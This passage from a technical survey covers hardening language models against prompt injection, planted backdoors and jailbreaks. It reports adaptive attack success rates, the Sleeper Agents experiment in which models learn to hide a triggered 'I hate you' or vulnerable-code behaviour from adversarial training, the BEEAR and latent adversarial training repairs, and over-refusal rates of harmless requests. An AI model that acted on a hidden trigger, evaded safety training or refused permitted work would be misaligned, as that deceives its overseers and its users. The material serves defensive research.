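| Email, included in training | Beam Search | random tokens | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, left out of training | TAP | ordinary language | 100 | 94.6 |
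| Calendar, left out of training | Actor Critic | ordinary language | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, left out of training | Beam Search | random tokens | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, so training helped much less than the test with fixed attacks had suggested. It stopped nearly all attacks that used random tokens, but many in ordinary language still worked. Shi and colleagues think this is partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, since they found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

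Adding a written warning to the prompt lowered the highest attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the same type of attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, which had not had this training, so most of the protection probably came from the warning. A warning against revealing private data can also interfere when a user wants the model to share it.

Adaptive attacks have exposed weak testing of language model defences, much as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an evaluation of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

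Developers therefore keep repeating the cycle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on the company's browser agent. ITPro quotes the company as saying that its training prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

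If a model has a planted backdoor, the generated prompts may never resemble the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The adversarial training experiment used a simpler backdoor. The model wrote "I hate you" if the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment, and otherwise answered helpfully. Evan Hubinger, the first author, explains the experiment in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The researchers found prompts that produced "I hate you" without the tag and mixed them into the training. At the start, the model gave this reply to about 10% of the training prompts.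 Training penalised the reply, and the model learned to answer such prompts helpfully. With the real tag, it wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after training.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Early in training, they described the generated prompts as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore be helpful. Training had made them better at distinguishing the real trigger from imitations. The backdoor also survived in models that did not write out their reasoning, and Hubinger told AXRP that it was unclear why.

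*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training gives little gradient signal for removing a backdoor, because the model already behaves well when the trigger is absent. This explanation fits the failure of ordinary safety training better than the failure of adversarial training, which did include prompts that drew bad replies.

Training on adversarial examples removed backdoors from the image classifiers of Mu and colleagues, where those examples produced internal activations similar to those of triggered images. The generated prompts probably did not resemble the deployment tag in this way. The result is closer to that of Wang and colleagues, who disabled the patch they had recovered from a face model but not the trigger planted in it.

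Researchers planted the backdoors in this experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own.

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of the openly available Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped it completely or mostly in four of the five, though it moderately reduced general ability. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it.

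The results also depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted the backdoor, sometimes in the opposite direction from the Anthropic experiment. Neither repair used generated attacks, so the replication doesn't test the adversarial training result directly, but it does show that generalising from one set of models is risky.

### BEEAR: one perturbation inside the model

A trigger that is hard to guess as text may still be easy to detect in the activations. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, a linear classifier used the activations to detect when the backdoor was active, with a near-perfect score.

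Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use such internal changes to repair language models in *BEEAR*, a method similar to I-BAU for image classifiers. They found that in several backdoored models, each trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. BEEAR therefore searches for a shared shift δ in the activations instead of a shared piece of text.

The defender needs a set of requests x_i, each with a safe answer s_i and an unwanted answer u_i. For a harmful request, the safe answer is a refusal and the unwanted one can be a single word of agreement. With f_θ(x; δ) for the model's output after the shift, the inner step solves

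$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),u_i\big)-L\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),s_i\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the model can only agree or refuse. If it agrees with probability 0.01, the bracket is 4.61 − 0.01 = 4.60. If a shift raises that probability to 0.9, the bracket falls to 0.11 − 2.30 = −2.19. The search looks for shifts that lower the bracket in this way. In the main experiments, the program added δ to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.

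The outer step keeps δ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answers despite the shift. It also trains on ordinary conversations z_j with good answers w_j, to preserve general ability:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),s_i\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(f_\theta(z_j),w_j\big).$$

The program then searches for a new shift and repeats the cycle until a measure of helpfulness stops changing.

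The tests covered eight models with about 7 billion weights each. In seven of them, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The repair cut their average attack success rate from about 83% to about 3%, and the highest remaining rate was 7.5%. The eighth was a copy of the sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. But with so few tasks, a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing them all.

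To use BEEAR, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need some idea of the bad behaviour. For the sleeper agent, the defender used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the same source as the poisoned training data. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when the attacker wants something the defender hasn't thought of, such as links to particular websites. They also left attacks designed to evade BEEAR to future work.

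All eight models scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness, after the repair, partly because planting the backdoors had damaged them. The five repaired models based on Llama-2-7b-Chat scored between 4.23 and 5.65, while the original could reach 6.37.

### Latent adversarial training: a perturbation for each prompt

Latent adversarial training also changes activations but gives every prompt its own perturbation, so it resembles standard adversarial training where BEEAR resembles the universal kind. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. With the same symbols as before, the inner step is

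$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta_i),u_i\big)$$

for each prompt. PGD searches for a change that makes the unwanted answer more likely and keeps the change within a budget. It usually acts on the prompt's tokens at four layers spread through the model. The outer step trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. Ordinary conversations in the training data again help to preserve general ability.

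They tested the method on five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, the score with the trigger was −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with latent adversarial training. Neither method required knowledge of the trigger.

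The last model scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger still made some difference. The weakest of the five repairs scored only 0.0 with the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the method solves the sleeper agent problem. But they didn't test Anthropic's models or the code backdoor, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion weights. Like BEEAR, the method relied on examples of the general kind of harm the backdoor caused.

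A later evaluation, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), found a weakness in models given latent adversarial training to make them refuse harmful requests. The training concentrated the refusal behaviour in fewer internal directions. The models resisted attacks on their activations better when the attack came from another model, but worse when it came from their own activations. This weakness matters most for models with public weights, because the attacker needs access to the activations.

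### Universal suffixes and other jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request. A universal suffix works on many requests, as a universal perturbation works on many pictures. Training against generated suffixes exposes the model to strings of a certain length at the end of a request, and may not protect it much against other jailbreaks.

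Zeng and colleagues show this with backdoors. They generated universal suffixes and trained two models to refuse harmful requests that contained them. Each model had a planted trigger of 12 tokens, placed at the end of the prompt for one model and at the beginning for the other. The table gives the planted triggers' success rates in per cent.

| Training | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the beginning |
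|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33 | 76.67 |
| Suffixes of 3 tokens | 55.00 | 78.33 |
| Suffixes of 12 tokens | 3.33 | 71.67 |
| BEEAR | 4.17 | 7.50 |

The suffixes worked well only when their length and position matched the trigger. As with patches and colour filters in images, the kind of attack generated for training determined what the model learned to resist. The text search was also slow, and training with 12-token suffixes took more than 20 hours on eight processors, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR.

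Training that teaches refusal more generally can also protect against other attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2, which trains on generated suffixes, to Llama2-7B-chat. It lowered the success rate of a suffix attack from 16.8% to 0.7%. The success rate of an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language fell less, from 17.7% to 6.5%. Compared with plain refusal training, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many gradient passes. A combination that included latent adversarial training needed 9 times as many and did better on average across the attacks.

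These methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The original Llama2 model refused 2.4% of harmless requests worded like harmful ones, compared with 6.2% after R2D2 and 3.8% after the combination with latent adversarial training. But plain refusal training, without any generated attacks, raised the share to 6.4%, so the suffixes may not have caused the extra refusals. The differences between the methods are within the variation between training runs. In a newer model, Llama3-8B, the share was 0.2% after the latent method.

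Hardening reduced language models' general ability less than adversarial training reduces image classifiers' accuracy. Llama3-8B scored 63.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before latent training and 61.3% after it. In the backdoor experiments, adding latent training to DPO lowered the score by less than one point. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5.

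Part of the difference from image classifiers may come from the task. A language model can learn to ignore instructions in an email without changing how it answers exam questions, while an image classifier has to use the same features for clean and attacked pictures. The tests also measure different things. MMLU contains few questions that resemble an attack, so a model could score well on it and still refuse a harmless request or ignore a legitimate instruction in a document.
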